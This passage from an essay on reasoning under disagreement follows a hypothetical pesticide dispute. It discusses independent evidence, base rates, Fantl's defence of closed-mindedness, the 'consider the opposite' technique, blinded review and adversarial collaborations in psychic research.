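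Kelly points out that a few people who reach the same conclusion separately can be better evidence than millions who got it from one another. The case for Islam, he says, wouldn't be any stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. Fifty thousand people who share one video therefore add little evidence for its claims. Foreign regulators who run their own tests, and have no reason to protect this manufacturer, add much more evidence. A lack of dissent may also not be evidence of anything. Kelly imagines a tyrant who eliminates everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute, and this doesn't show that the other side is right. Believers who suspect that officials have silenced witnesses can make the same point, though they need evidence that this happened.

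Base rates matter most when the two dossiers are equally good. The dossiers then cancel out, and Ruth and Owen should return to the probability they would have given a cover-up before reading either, which need not be 50%. If regulators hide evidence of harm in one dispute out of twenty, that probability is 5%. The camp with the better estimate of how often regulators do this therefore has an advantage. Owen may dispute the figure, but he and Ruth would then be arguing about regulators' past conduct, which they can investigate, rather than about whose list of faults is longer.

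So Ruth may have good reasons to think that her camp is right, but they don't come from her tally. A theory such as the faked moon landing fails several of these tests at once, and nobody has to treat its supporters as equally likely to be right.

### Arguments that one can't fault

Ruth may also meet an argument against the regulator that she can't fault. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" to someone who has spent significant time on it, finds each step compelling and can't expose a flaw. On his definition, people are closed-minded towards an argument if they wouldn't become less confident in their own view even if they found the argument apparently flawless. He defends being closed-minded in many ordinary situations.

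Everyone accepts that people can sometimes know a claim is false without finding the flaw in an argument for it. People who can't find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 equals 0 still know that it doesn't, and an audience can know that a rabbit didn't appear from nowhere without knowing how the conjurer did the trick. Fantl extends this to controversial questions in politics, religion and science. An argument undermines a person's knowledge least when it would be unsurprising for that person to miss its flaw, as when a layperson is faced with statistics.

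Failing to find a flaw in an argument can be much stronger evidence for its conclusion when the reader is an expert. Suppose Ruth is 95% confident that the regulator is honest, and then reads a statistical argument that it isn't. If she would find no flaw in 90% of such arguments with true conclusions and 80% of those with false ones, finding none should lower her confidence only to about 94%. A statistician who started with the same confidence might also find no flaw in 90% of the arguments with true conclusions, but in only 5% of those with false ones. Finding none should then lower the statistician's confidence to about 51%.

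Fantl thinks ignorance can protect a person's knowledge from an apparently flawless argument, but only if that knowledge rests on something the person is competent to judge, and some such arguments do destroy knowledge. He applies this to psychic phenomena. Researchers have combined many controlled studies that seem to show such phenomena exist, and most people can't assess the statistics. Fantl thinks these people can still know that there are no psychic powers, partly because their sense that this is obvious may rest on a lifetime of experience.

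He then goes further than the philosophers who merely allow laypeople to dismiss a theory. If Ruth knows that an argument's conclusion is false, being willing to change her mind means being willing to move towards a falsehood, so she shouldn't engage with the argument open-mindedly. Engaging with a closed mind is often insincere, disrespectful or ineffective, so in many cases she shouldn't engage at all.

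This advice is only for people who know they are right, and Ruth can't always tell whether she is one of them. If Owen is wrong but feels equally certain, he will think the advice applies to him too. His mistake wouldn't refute Fantl, whose argument starts from knowledge, not a feeling of certainty. But the possibility of such a mistake makes the advice risky to follow on any question where selective scrutiny may have produced the certainty. Ruth's confidence in the regulator rests partly on reports she didn't read closely, so it is a poor basis for following the advice. Fantl opens the book with Bertrand Russell's opinion that there is almost always too little open-mindedness in practice.

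### Considering the opposite result

Ruth could try to scrutinise both sides more evenly. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a way to do this with a version of the capital punishment experiment. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. The researchers told other students to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students no longer favoured the study that agreed with them, and their opinions didn't move further apart.

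The instruction probably worked because it told the students what to do, whereas advice to be objective doesn't help someone who already feels objective. The students judged the two studies more evenly, but this doesn't show that they found more real faults, since Ruth could treat two dossiers equally by becoming careless with both.

Ballantyne adds that the method can backfire, because people who try hard to argue against their first judgment sometimes end up more convinced of it. One reason may be that they take the difficulty of finding counterarguments as evidence that they were right. In experiments on hindsight, people who had to list many ways an event could have turned out differently found this hard, and became surer that the outcome had been inevitable. Ruth might do better to look for two serious objections to the regulator's dossier than for ten, since ten may be hard to find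 even if the dossier is flawed.

### Hiding the source

Ruth could also ask someone to remove the names from both dossiers before she reads them. In 2022 a team led by the economist Jürgen Huber invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, which a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior colleague. Among reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's.

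This is strong evidence that names change experts' verdicts on identical work. It doesn't show that the reviewers who saw no name were the most accurate, since nobody had an independent measure of the paper's quality. A name can also be useful information on points that Ruth can't check, such as whether the farm workers exist.

Ruth can keep most of the benefit by reading in two stages. First she would check the methods and arguments without knowing who wrote them, and write down the faults. Then she would learn the names and decide how far to trust the parts she couldn't check. Removing the names isn't enough for a partisan dossier, because its conclusion reveals which side wrote it. Whoever prepares the copies would also have to hide the results, so that Ruth judges each survey before she knows what it found.

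### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on how to interpret the results. This lets both sides object before they know whom the results will favour. Researchers have tried the method in studies of psychic phenomena, a field where believers and sceptics have accused each other of bias for more than a century.

In the 1990s the psychologist Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, and Marilyn Schlitz, who believed there was good evidence for psychic abilities, jointly tested whether people's bodies react when someone secretly watches them over a video link. Both used the same laboratory, equipment and procedure. Schlitz's participants seemed to react and Wiseman's didn't, and they got the same result when they repeated the experiment. A later joint study found no effect for either of them. Each had to explain results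 from a procedure both had approved, though the collaboration didn't settle the question quickly.

A larger project repeated a 2011 experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem, in which people seemed to guess slightly better than chance which of two curtains on a screen would hide a picture. A panel of believers and sceptics agreed on the design, and the researchers published the data as they collected it. Bem had reported that 53.07% of guesses were right. The new study, published in 2023, found 49.89%, where chance would give 50%. Because believers had approved the method in advance, they couldn't easily dismiss the result as the work of hostile researchers.

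The evidence for adversarial collaboration consists mostly of individual cases like these. Nobody has randomly assigned disputes to the method to test whether it leads to the truth more often than ordinary research. The people who volunteer may also be unusually willing to cooperate with opponents. The method is better suited to questions that a new study can answer than to questions about what a few people secretly did in 1963, although the two sides could still agree in advance on which documents would change their minds.

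A new study could answer Ruth and Owen's question about the pesticide. They could ask for a survey of several hundred farm workers, with a comparison group, that follows up anyone who quits. Before it starts, each would write down what result would count against their own side. They would also have to agree on who collects the data, which may be the hardest part, since Owen won't accept the regulator and Ruth won't accept the campaign group.
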